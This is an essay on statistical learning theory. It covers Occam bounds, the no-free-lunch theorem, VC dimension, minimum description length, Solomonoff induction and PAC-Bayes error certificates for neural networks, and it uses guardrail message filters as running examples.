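Even if short rules deserved special trust, it would be unclear which rules are short, because a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. For example, a filter might flag a message if it contains all ten words on list A, all ten on list B, or all ten on list C. Stated like this, the rule mentions 30 words. If the language allows only conditions of the form "contains at least one of these three words", all of which must hold, the same rule needs one condition for every way of taking a word from each list. That is 1,000 conditions,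 which mention 3,000 words.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each mention of a word takes about 13.3 bits, so the rule is about 400 bits long in one language and 40,000 in the other. If the rule labels 300,000 examples without error, the limit on its true error is about 0.1% in the first case and 9.2% in the second. The filter flags the same messages either way, and both limits are correct.

The language that makes the rule shorter is not the better one for learning. Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain that finding a rule of the "or" form that fits a sample is NP-hard, while an efficient algorithm exists for the language in which the rule is a hundred times longer. They take this as evidence that dependence on representation is a real feature of learning rather than a defect of the theory. They may be right, but that doesn't help anyone who wants to call one hypothesis simpler than another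 without mentioning a language.

The invariance theorem might seem to preserve an objective notion of simplicity, because every rule near the top of any computable list has low Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant. Scarcity and simplicity would then coincide.

The constant is a problem because it has to cover the decoder, which can be very large. For the 138 random networks, the decoder must contain the networks themselves, or about 138 million bits. That is far more than the eight bits in each codeword or even the million weights in each network, so the theorem gives no useful information about these networks. Much smaller constants also matter. The constant in Tromp's result for his very small language is 338 bits, and adding it to the 80-bit adjustment would raise the limit at 792 examples from 7.4% to 37%. Sterkenburg has argued separately that Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which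 relies on a universal computer, does not supply the missing justification either.

This undermines the idea that the code measures something about the rule itself, though it doesn't invalidate a certificate. In their textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David first present the bound as a justification of Occam's razor, but then write that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

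### No free lunch

Results from the 1990s, mainly by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, seem to rule out any general case for simplicity. The no-free-lunch theorem states that every learner does only as well as guessing on inputs it has not seen, when its performance is averaged uniformly over all possible target rules.

For example, three yes-or-no features give eight possible messages. Suppose the sample contains five of them. The other three can be labeled safe or unsafe in eight ways, all consistent with the sample. Whatever a learner predicts for one of the three, it is right in four of the eight labelings. Averaged over these labelings, a learner therefore gets 1.5 of the three right, whether it prefers simple rules or complicated ones.

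This is consistent with the Occam bound, which limits the error only of short rules that fit the labels. If the target were drawn uniformly from all possible rules, the labels would be as random as fair coin tosses. The probability that at least one of 2^80 filters matched the labels of 792 different messages would be at most 2^(80 − 792), or 2^(−712). Short rules would almost never fit, so the bound would almost never apply.

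Domingos used these theorems against the claim that simpler hypotheses tend to be more accurate. He argued that for every domain where the simpler hypothesis is more accurate, there is another where the reverse is true.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, answer that the uniform average is the wrong one to consider. Virtually all datasets drawn uniformly have high Kolmogorov complexity, but real problems disproportionately produce data of low complexity. They argue that neural networks are also biased toward low complexity, which would explain why one kind of learner does well on so many different problems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) had already shown formally that some learners do better than others on average when the possible targets are weighted by simplicity, using Kolmogorov complexity,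 instead of equally. However, the learners with the best properties in that paper are computable only in the limit, so nobody can run them to completion.

This is a reasonable answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it depends on a fact about the world that the error theorems neither assume nor prove. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say the remaining question is why the data people care about are so simple. Selection may be part of the explanation. Sterkenburg cites a suggestion by Duda and colleagues that people tend to ignore problems for which Occam's razor fails.

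The question is easier for a particular dataset, because one can test compressibility directly. If an 80-bit adjustment reproduces 792 labels, those labels are compressible given the frozen model, and this conclusion does not depend on a general premise about nature.

Experiments on whether simpler hypotheses are more accurate in practice have had mixed results. Schaffer (1993) and Webb (1996) found evidence against a general preference for simplicity. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch (2007) thought that earlier experiments had covered too few of the possible hypotheses. They sampled decision trees consistent with the training data in many real-world domains and reported convincing evidence for Occam's razor. Their result concerns decision trees, and neither it nor the opposing experiments establish a universal law.

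### Simple classes instead of simple rules

Sterkenburg accepts most of these objections but still defends a version of the razor for classes of hypotheses. He measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate some sets of three points in all eight possible ways but no set of four points in all sixteen.

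VC dimension does not depend on how the hypotheses are written down. Shalizi's 138 rules are complicated, but they form a simple class because they can produce at most 138 different labellings, so their VC dimension is at most 7 however long the rules are.

The opposite can happen too. Consider the curves sin(αx), which differ only in the single number α. They look simple, but they can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. (A count of bits would also reveal the problem, because labelling more points in every way requires α to have more digits.)

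The central theorem of statistical learning theory connects this measure to reliability. Call a class learnable if some method, given enough examples, will probably find a hypothesis almost as good as the best in the class, and if the number of examples needed does not depend on the distribution. A class is learnable in this sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to

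(VC dimension + ln(1/d)) / ε².

Here ε is the permitted gap between the true error of the chosen hypothesis and that of the best one.

Sterkenburg makes what he calls a means-ends argument. Someone who wants this guarantee must express what they already know about the problem as a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. So they have a reason to keep the class as simple as their knowledge allows.

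The qualification about knowledge is essential. The simplest possible class contains one hypothesis, so a learner restricted to it cannot learn anything. A small class may also contain no good hypothesis, and the learner is then guaranteed only to find one nearly as good as the best of the bad ones available.

Often people don't know enough to choose one small class confidently. Sterkenburg's later paper covers this case with structural risk minimisation, a method developed by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Before seeing the data, the learner divides a large class into a sequence of smaller ones. The learner then picks the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that increases with the VC dimension of the hypothesis's class. If every class contains a single hypothesis, the penalty depends only on the weight assigned to each hypothesis, and the method amounts to minimising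 an Occam bound.

One objection is that this works only if the truth happens to lie early in the sequence. The philosopher John Norton holds that appeals to simplicity always stand in for background facts of this kind. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) shows that penalising complexity can reduce or increase the number of examples needed for a guarantee, depending on whether a simple or a complex process generated the data.

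Sterkenburg replies that the gamble is good even for someone with no opinion about the truth. He considers 100 nested classes with equal weights and VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis lies in class 25, the error term in the guarantee is a little over half what it would be without the division into classes. If it lies in class 100, the term is only about 2% larger than without the division.

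Sterkenburg recognises that a bound 2% worse than a useless bound is still useless. But he says an unlucky learner will usually be able to tell, because the selected hypothesis will either have a high training error or come from late in the sequence. Both are signs that the original sequence was a poor choice, and the learner can then go back and choose another. This is sensible advice, but for a certificate, developers who design a new sequence after seeing the sample need either a fresh sample or an accounting of the alternatives they would have tried.

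The argument seems sound within these limits, but it supports less than the four-step argument was meant to. It gives a reason to restrict the search and penalize widening it, but not to prefer one division into classes over another, since any division fixed in advance has its own guarantees. The developers of the guardrail filters chose their list by choosing to adjust a particular pretrained model. A shorter list gives them a tighter bound, but whether it contains a good filter depends on what that model learned before they began.

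## Minimum description length and Solomonoff induction

The Occam bound depends on the length of a filter in bits and on the share of the sample the filter gets wrong. In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed measuring both in bits. His principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to prefer the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data, including the description of the hypothesis itself.

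### Describing a filter and its mistakes

Suppose two people both have the 792 messages from the small benchmark, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them to the other. Sending the labels one by one takes 792 bits. Alternatively, she can send a filter and then say which messages it gets wrong. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the length of such a two-part code as

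L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number that describe the data with its help.

If a filter makes k errors on n messages, there are "n choose k" sets of messages it could have got wrong, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits needed to identify the right set. Stating k takes about ten more bits, whichever filter she sends. Here is the calculation for a short filter that gets 5% of the messages wrong and a long one that gets 1% wrong, first on 792 messages and then on 7,920.

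| | Short filter | Long filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the filter | 80 | 400 |
| Bits for its errors on 792 messages | 225 | 62 |
| Total for 792 messages | 305 | 462 |
| Bits for its errors on 7,920 messages | 2,280 | 641 |
| Total for 7,920 messages | 2,360 | 1,041 |

MDL selects the short filter on the small sample and the long filter on the large one. The long filter takes 320 more bits to describe regardless of sample size, but the number of bits needed to describe errors grows with the sample.

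The weak point is L(H), the length of the hypothesis. Grünwald warns that because this length depends on the code, the choice of hypothesis risks becoming arbitrary. Kolmogorov complexity does not solve this in practice, because it is uncomputable and, for small samples, still depends on the machine. Practical MDL instead uses less expressive codes whose lengths people can calculate.

Rissanen's later work reduced the arbitrariness by giving a whole family of hypotheses one code. The preferred code uses the fewest extra bits, in the worst case over all possible data, compared with the member of the family that fits best in hindsight. For biased coins, a family with one adjustable number, this code uses about 5 extra bits on 792 tosses.

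### Coding each item with a model trained on the earlier ones

Prequential coding also avoids writing down the hypothesis. The sender trains a model on the items so far, uses its forecast to code the next item, adds that item to the training data and repeats. By Kraft's inequality, every forecasting method gives a code that uses log₂(1/p) bits, ignoring rounding, for an item to which the method gave probability p.

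For example, suppose that after s of the first m messages were safe, the next one is forecast to be safe with probability (s + ½)/(m + 1). If the first eight messages are all safe, their forecasts rise from 1/2 through 3/4 and 5/6 to 15/16, and the eight labels together take 2.3 bits instead of 8. If the ninth is unsafe, that outcome had a forecast probability of 1/18, so its label takes 4.2 bits.

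The parameters of the model never appear in the message. The receiver repeats the training on the labels decoded so far and arrives at the same forecasts. This works for a network with millions of weights too, as long as the training is exactly reproducible. A needlessly flexible model still pays for its flexibility, because it forecasts badly until it has seen enough data. (A variant called requential coding, which describes the trained network itself, matters later for language models.)

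*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) compares prequential coding to cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Unlike cross-validation, prequential coding tests only on the next item in the sequence and always scores forecasts by the logarithm of their probability.

### Choosing a filter and limiting its error

MDL is a rule for choosing between models. It picks the short filter, at 305 bits, over the long one, at 462, but neither number is an error rate or gives the probability that the choice is wrong.

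A limit on the short filter's error has to come from another theorem. The exact version of the Occam bound limits the error to about 18% for the short filter, as calculated earlier, and about 33% for the long one. Here the bound and MDL rank the filters the same way, but they can differ in other cases.

A prequential code length does not bound the error of the final model, although it seems closer to a test result because the model predicts each item before training on it. Each prediction comes from a different version of the model, so the total covers the whole course of training, including the early errors.

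### Convergence when the truth is on the list

The classic theorem on whether MDL chooses well, published by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover in 1991, concerns two-part codes for hypotheses that are probability distributions. As Grünwald and Roos summarise it, the distribution that MDL selects converges to the true one as the sample grows, often quickly, if three assumptions hold. First, the data are i.i.d. from a distribution that the hypotheses include or can approximate. Second, the code assigns short enough codewords to hypotheses close to that distribution. Third, the sum of 2^(−ηL) over all hypotheses, where L is the length of each hypothesis's codeword, is finite for some η below 1, which is a stronger condition than Kraft's inequality.

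The proof uses what Grünwald and Roos call no-hypercompression, the fact that any fixed false distribution has probability at most 2^(−k) of compressing the data at least k bits better than the true distribution does. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the ratio of the false probability to the true one has a mean of at most 1. A false hypothesis can therefore beat the true one only by chance, and this is less likely when its codeword is longer, because it must compress the data better by enough bits to make up the difference in length. Adding up these probabilities over all hypotheses is the same step as dividing the failure probability among hypotheses in the Occam bound.

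This result is reassuring about MDL as a method, but it doesn't give a numerical bound for a particular filter. How fast the selected distribution approaches the truth depends on how few bits the code needs to describe something close to the truth, which nobody knows beforehand. The result also assumes that the hypotheses include or can approximate the truth, which is a strong assumption for a message filter.

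### When every model is wrong

That last assumption is essential. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) constructs a learning problem in which MDL keeps choosing a bad classifier no matter how much data it gets, even though a better one is on the list.

Their construction, in terms of filters, uses a list containing one good filter, which mislabels 20% of messages, and infinitely many bad ones, which each mislabel 35%. Hard messages make up 70% of the total, and the rest are easy. The bad filters always label easy messages correctly, and each has a 50% chance of labeling a hard message correctly, independently of the others.

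In a sample of 1,000 messages, about 700 are hard, and a given bad filter gets all of the hard ones right with probability 2^(−700). Because the list is infinite, one of the first 2^700 or so bad filters will make no errors. Stating its position in the list takes about 700 bits, and it has no errors to describe. The good filter has a short codeword but makes about 200 errors, which take about 722 bits to describe. Both figures leave out terms that become negligible as the sample grows. MDL therefore picks the bad filter. With ten times as much data, the lengths are about 7,000 bits for a bad filter and 7,220 for the good one, so MDL picks another bad filter.

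The largest gap this argument produces is 16 percentage points, when the best filter errs 20% of the time. Bayesian inference, which weights every filter by how well it fits the labels instead of picking one, fails in the same way. Grünwald and Langford also prove an upper limit on the Bayesian error rate. If the best filter errs 5% of the time, for instance, the Bayesian forecasts will err at most about 29% of the time on average in the long run.

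The models are wrong because MDL and Bayesian inference here turn a filter into a probability distribution by assuming that it is equally likely to err on every message. In a variant of the construction, the good filter is the best one possible, but it errs only on hard messages. A code that exploited this would need only about 604 bits to describe its errors, and the good filter would win, but no distribution on the list represents this pattern of errors. If the good filter's distribution were true, a given bad filter would beat it by 722 bits with probability at most 2^(−722). The actual probability is 2^(−700), so no-hypercompression fails for the good filter.

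The Occam bound does not share this weakness. A filter whose codeword takes 0.7 bits per message has a limit of about 38% even with no training errors. More data of this kind will not lower that limit, because the codeword of the next flawless filter grows with the sample. The good filter's limit, however, falls towards 20%. Grünwald and Langford prove that a learner who minimises the Occam bound always approaches the best error rate on the list. A developer who wants a low error rate rather than a short description therefore has good reason to minimise the bound.

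How much this matters in practice is less clear. The list of filters has to be infinite and rich enough to fit any labels, and the largest gaps require codewords that lengthen slowly down the list, with about log₂ k bits for the k-th filter. Doubling the codeword lengths shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. When the best error rate is 5%, MDL can still settle at just over 7%. The doubled code satisfies Barron and Cover's condition on spare room, so the failure is not simply due to a careless code. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians seldom convert yes-or-no classifiers into distributions in this way, though people who apply MDL to classification often do.

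Later work found the problem in less contrived settings. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), Grünwald and van Ommen tested ordinary linear regression on simulated data. The model assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere, but in the data it was not. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference put its weight on ever more complicated models. Grünwald and Roos add that when the list of models is finite, MDL eventually finds the best one, but it may choose arbitrarily bad ones at fairly large sample sizes. They also cite a case in which the problem appeared with real data.

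Grünwald and van Ommen's fix is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data to a power η, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1. In MDL terms, this multiplies L(D|H) by η and leaves L(H) unchanged. With η = ½, the good filter's errors add 361 bits per thousand messages, while the flawless bad filter still takes 700, so the good filter has the shorter total description. The right η depends on how wrong the models are. Standard Bayesian inference cannot learn it from the data, so they propose SafeBayes, a procedure that chooses η based on how well the forecasts perform as the data come in. They describe its results on their data only as "quite encouraging".

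### Predicting with every program at once

MDL as described so far selects one hypothesis from a limited list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed keeping every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines M(x) as the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when its program is generated by fair coin tosses. A particular program of l bits has probability 2^(−l), so strings with short programs get a high M(x). To predict what follows x, one compares M for the possible continuations.

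This amounts to taking a weighted average over all processes that a computer can carry out, including random ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a one-line proof of what such averages achieve. Suppose process i has weight wᵢ and gives a sequence x the probability μᵢ(x). The average gives x the probability

w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + w₃μ₃(x) + …,

which is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i, because none of the terms is negative. Taking logarithms and changing the sign,

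loss of the average ≤ loss of process i + log₂(1/wᵢ),

where the loss on a sequence is the total of log₂(1/p) over the forecasts made along the way, exactly as in prequential coding. If there are just two forecasters with weight ½ each, their average loses at most one bit more than the better of them, in total and for ever.

In Solomonoff induction, a process with a K-bit program has a weight of about 2^(−K), so the predictor's excess loss relative to that process is at most about K bits. If the process generates the data, its complexity therefore limits the predictor's expected total excess error over all time. When the process is deterministic, each wrong guess means that the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of loss. The predictor will therefore make at most about 1,000 wrong guesses on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, even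 if the sequence never ends.

The argument does not need i.i.d. sampling. Hoeffding's inequality uses independence to generalise from a sample to unseen messages, but the only inequality used here is that a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as each term, which holds for every sequence. The process that produces the sequence may have a memory, follow a trend or change its behaviour on a schedule, as long as a program can describe it.

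### Whether the bound supports simplicity

Some advocates say this justifies Occam's razor, which the theorems about samples could not do. They argue that because the predictor favours sequences with short descriptions and provably succeeds on every computable process, favouring short descriptions must be a reliable policy.

Sterkenburg objected in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) that this argument assumes what it should justify. Any weighted average does well on the processes it gives weight to, but someone who averages over a list of processes has already assumed that the true process is on the list, or at least that something on it predicts well. Solomonoff assumed that the data come from a process a computer can carry out, and the apparent preference for simplicity is this assumption in another form.

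The one-line proof supports him, since it uses only the positivity of the weight wᵢ. If a process with a million-bit program is given a weight of one half, the excess loss relative to that process is at most one bit. His 2026 chapter adds that the coin tosses can be replaced with many other random sources, which define the same class of predictors but with weights that no longer correspond to program length. He concludes that the predictor succeeds because it gives weight to everything on the list, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. This seems right. The bound still holds, but it depends on the list and its weights rather than on simplicity, much like the bound that Shalizi's very long rules satisfy.

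### Bounded programs and neural networks

If the bound holds without i.i.d. sampling, it might apply to an AI system that meets unfamiliar inputs. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, adapts it with this aim. (SLT is singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks whose main results assume i.i.d. data. AIT is algorithmic information theory.)

He first separates inputs from labels. The predictor sees an input, such as a message, forecasts its label, then learns the true label and updates. The inputs may arrive in any order and from any source, because the proof takes them as given, but the process that produces a label from an input must stay fixed. If that process has a C-bit program, the predictor's expected total loss exceeds the unavoidable loss from randomness in the labels by at most C bits.

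His predictor gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length T, but still favours simple ones. If T is 100 and a program needs only 60 bits, the computer never reads the other 40, so 2^40 of the 2^100 programs do the same thing and together have a weight of 2^(−60).

He then limits each program to a fixed amount of memory and running time, which makes the predictor computable. The predictor may be unable to run the true process within these limits, so the bound compares it with programs that fit within them. For any such program, the predictor's expected total loss is at most the program's own expected loss plus its length in bits. Switching to another universal machine adds a constant to the bound and may require somewhat more memory and time. The predictor is still impractical, because with T = 100 it would have to run about 10^30 programs on every input.

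For neural networks, Bushnaq replaces programs with settings of the weights. The predictor starts by treating every setting within some range as equally probable, and averages the forecasts of all of them, updating as labels arrive. Pick any one setting w*, and a tolerance ε. Let C be the base-2 logarithm of the whole volume of settings divided by the volume of those that behave like w*, meaning that on every possible input their log-probabilities are within ε bits of its own. Then over N inputs,

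expected loss of the average ≤ expected loss of w* + C + Nε.

So C serves as the description length of w* to the required precision. If a fraction 2^(−1000) of all settings match w* to within 0.001 bits per message, the total excess across 100,000 messages is at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits, or 0.011 bits per message.

Singular learning theory uses a similar volume, but counts settings that perform well on average over the training distribution. Because Bushnaq drops the i.i.d. assumption, settings must instead agree with w* on every input the system might meet. Fewer settings meet this stricter condition, so C should be larger.

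Nobody has measured C for a real network, and Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods used to estimate the volume in singular learning theory could measure it. He also asks how similar the two kinds of predictor are. He conjectures that a predictor built from bounded programs can match one built from networks to within the number of bits needed to describe the architecture, and guesses that something like this is true. He thinks the converse, that a predictor built from networks can match any bounded program to within a similar fixed number of bits, is false in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials. It might hold for architectures that can imitate a universal computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps. In his attempts at a proof, he had trouble keeping unused weights from disturbing the calculation.

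His predictor also differs from the networks people use. Developers train a network by gradient descent and deploy a single setting of the weights, whereas the bound applies to an average over all settings. An argument connecting the two would need to show that the trained network behaves like the average.

### What a certificate would still need

A developer cannot calculate the right-hand side of Solomonoff's bound because it contains K, the complexity of the process that generates the data. Even an upper limit on K requires a program for that process, and a developer who had one could use it to make the predictions. Bushnaq's bounded version allows a comparison with a known program, whose length the developer can count, but the bound then contains that program's loss on future data, which is unknown. The Occam bound avoids this problem because it uses the training error instead, which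 the developer can measure.

The ideal predictor is also uncomputable, and no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee for all computable sequences. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

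Solomonoff's defenders reply that his predictor is an ideal which real methods can approximate. Sterkenburg answers that every computable approximation loses the one property that made the ideal attractive, and that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to another objection, that predictors based on different machines disagree. The usual answer is that these predictors converge in the long run, but no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour, so defenders cannot rely on both answers.

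Even for a computable predictor with a known K, the bound would limit only the total error. Suppose the rule behind the labels is "safe up to message 738,214, unsafe from then on", which has a short program. After 738,214 safe messages in a row, the predictor will give a probability close to 1 that the next one is safe too. It will be wrong just when a filter is first needed, and the bound easily allows this mistake. In the network example, an excess of 1,100 bits over 100,000 messages could come from 100 messages on which the predictor gave the right label a probability of 1 in 2,048, with perfect forecasts for all the others.

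With i.i.d. data such a concentration would be a coincidence, since every message comes from the same distribution. Without that assumption there is no single distribution, so there is no single true error for a certificate to limit. Grünwald and Roos note that even in well-behaved statistical models, where the total error grows only with the logarithm of n, it is an open question how to prove what the expected error is at a particular step. The bound allows about K bits of excess loss in total, but nobody knows K, so even after a long run of correct predictions nobody can tell how much more loss the bound allows.

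## PAC-Bayes bounds and the first certificates for neural networks

Anyone can compute the Occam bound for a real network, but it counts every bit of every weight. One of the networks in Dziugaite and Roy (2017), *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, has 471,000 weights, which take about 15 million bits at 32 bits each. With 55,000 training images, the penalty reaches 1 at about 160,000 bits, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Most of the precision in the weights is unnecessary, because small changes to them hardly alter the network's answers. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, count only the precision that the network needs.

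### From one hypothesis to a distribution

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over hypotheses rather than to a single hypothesis. The developers fix a distribution P, the prior, before they see the sample. After training they pick another distribution Q, the posterior, by any method they like, not necessarily Bayes' rule.

The role of code length passes to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P:

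KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) over hypotheses h drawn from Q.

The KL divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on hypotheses that are improbable under P. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

Suppose P gives equal probability to all 2^80 of the 80-bit adjustments to a guardrail model, and 2^20 of them work equally well. Specifying one adjustment takes 80 bits. If Q is spread evenly over the good ones, Q(h)/P(h) is 2^60 for each of them, so the divergence is only 60 bits. The other 20 bits select one of the good adjustments, and since any of them will do, a sender could use those bits to carry a different message. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) describes the divergence as the average code length minus the bits the sender gets back.

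### Three forms of the bound

Let a be the average training error of hypotheses drawn from Q, and b their average true error. McAllester's bound, with constants that Andreas Maurer improved in 2004, states that with probability at least 1 − d over the draw of n examples, every Q satisfies

b ≤ a + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/d)) / (2n) ).

Like the Occam bound, the PAC-Bayes bound requires i.i.d. sampling and a loss between 0 and 1. It holds for all posteriors Q at once, so the developers can search for the Q that minimizes the right-hand side.

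The Occam bound is nearly a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound. Let Q put all its probability on one hypothesis with an L-bit codeword, and let P give that hypothesis probability 2^(−L). Then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/2^(−L)) = L ln 2, and the bound differs from the Occam bound only in having ln(2√n/d) in place of ln(1/d). For the 80-bit adjustment with 792 examples and d = 0.05, this raises the penalty from 0.192 to 0.199. The posterior spread over 2^20 good adjustments has a penalty of 0.175.

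John Langford and Matthias Seeger found a tighter form in 2001. Write

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

the same expression as in the sharper version of the Occam bound. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every Q satisfies

kl(a‖b) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/d)) / n,

and the limit on the true error is the largest b for which this holds. McAllester's form follows from it because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(b − a)². That step gives away a lot when errors are rare.

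The proof averages over the prior instead of adding up failure probabilities the way the Occam proof did. For a fixed hypothesis, take n times the kl between its training error and its true error. If n is at least 8, the exponential of this quantity has a mean of at most 2√n over random samples. Since P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over hypotheses drawn from P. Markov's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − d, the exponential's average over P for the actual sample is at most 2√n/d. To get from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that the mean of any quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the mean of its exponential under P. Dividing by n and using the convexity of kl gives the Langford–Seeger bound.

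Olivier Catoni's form, for a loss that is either 0 or 1, is

b ≤ (1 − exp(−γa − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/d))/n)) / (1 − e^(−γ)),

where γ is a positive number fixed in advance. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use a version with small extra terms that allow the developers to choose γ afterwards. At the best γ, Catoni's limit equals the Langford–Seeger limit without the 2√n, so the two rarely differ much. Both are far better than the square-root form when the divergence is large compared with n.

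### Why weights that tolerate noise cost few bits

For neural networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions, with independent noise on each weight. If the prior for a weight has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, and the posterior has mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence for that weight is

½ × [ ln(s₀²/s²) + (m − m₀)²/s₀² + s²/s₀² − 1 ],

and the total for the network is the sum over its weights.

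If the prior on a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training sets the weight to 0.5, the weight's description length depends on how much noise the network can tolerate in it.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Cost of the weight in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.18 |

When the noise is small, halving it adds almost exactly one bit, like writing a number to one more binary place. A weight that has no effect on the answers can keep its prior distribution, which adds no bits.

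The middle term depends on how far training has moved the weight. If the prior and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight that ends up 0.5 from the prior's mean contributes 18 bits, but one that ends up 0.05 away contributes only 0.18. Dziugaite and Roy therefore centre the prior on the random initial weights rather than on zero. This is legitimate because those weights do not depend on the data. The divergence for their network with 471,000 weights is 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 63 weights.

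The idea predates the bounds. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small networks by minimising the sum of the squared error and the description length of the noisy weights. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a network in a "flat minimum", where the training error changes little as the weights move, takes fewer digits to describe than one in a sharp minimum. Neither pair computed a bound on the error rate.

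Independent noise measures this tolerance crudely. If two weights can change a lot only if they change together, the independent noise on each still has to be small, so the divergence overstates how much precision the network needs.

### Which predictor the certificate covers

The b in these bounds is the average true error over Q, which is the error rate of a randomised predictor that draws new weights from Q for every input. It is also the expected error of a single network drawn from Q and kept, but that network may be worse than average. If b is at most 16%, up to half of the networks in Q could still have a true error of 32% or higher.

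Companies normally deploy one fixed network. There are several ways to extend a certificate to something closer to that:

- **Majority vote.** A vote among all the networks in Q goes wrong only on inputs that at least half of them get wrong, so its true error is at most 2b. Running it means evaluating many networks on each input.
- **A single draw.** García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, mention several "de-randomization" methods, which bound the error of one network sampled from Q.
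- **A limit on the effect of the noise.** Neyshabur and co-authors bounded the difference between a fixed network and its noisy version. According to Zhou and colleagues, the resulting limits are vacuous even for handwritten digits.
- **A point mass.** If Q contains a single compressed network, the bound covers that network directly. The developers then lose the saving from noise, and they have to deploy the compressed network, because the certificate does not extend to the original.

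Even the training error of a randomised network has to be estimated, because nobody can average over infinitely many settings of the weights. Dziugaite and Roy draw 150,000 networks from Q and allow an extra 1% failure probability for the estimate. The PAC-Bayes bound has its own 2.5% failure probability, so their certificates hold with probability 96.5%.

### Certificates for image classifiers

In 2001 Langford and Rich Caruana computed PAC-Bayes certificates for networks with two hidden units, trained on several hundred examples. Dziugaite and Roy extended the method to networks with far more weights than training examples. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and simplified the task to telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, they ran 200,000 more steps that adjusted the weights and the amount of noise on each weight to lower the bound.

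For six networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, the certified error was between 16.1% and 22.3%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these certificates were informative, and no one had obtained such numbers for networks of this kind before. The certified errors were still several times the randomised networks' actual test error of 3.2–3.5%. The extra training had also raised the test error, which was only 1.3–1.8% for the original networks.

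The bound also depended on the choice of formula. For the network with 471,000 weights, which had a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144 nats, the Langford–Seeger formula limits the error on new images to 16.1%, while McAllester's limits it to about 24%. As a check, Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network on random labels, which it memorised almost perfectly. The bound was 1.35. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing, which is correct for a network that could only guess on new images.

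Zhou and colleagues wanted certificates for networks that engineers had trained and compressed in the usual way. Their main test was ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained MobileNet, a network designed for phones, removed 67% of its weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values. The compressed network took 452 KiB, and allowing for the noise that the remaining weights could tolerate reduced its effective size to 350 KiB, or about 2.9 million bits.

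The certified error was 96.5%, slightly below the 99.9% error rate of random guessing among 1,000 categories, which made this the first non-vacuous certificate on ImageNet. The pruned network was actually wrong on about 40% of the validation images. The certificate uses Catoni's form of the bound because McAllester's would have given a limit well above 100% for the same network. If the network gets five guesses per image and only one has to be right, the certified error falls to 89%.

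They also applied the plain code-length bound to SqueezeNet, an existing compressed network of 0.47 MiB, and got 98.6% for the fixed network. On the full ten-digit MNIST, their certificate was 46%. They estimated that a sharp certificate on ImageNet would require an effective size of around 30 KiB, less than a tenth of what they had achieved.

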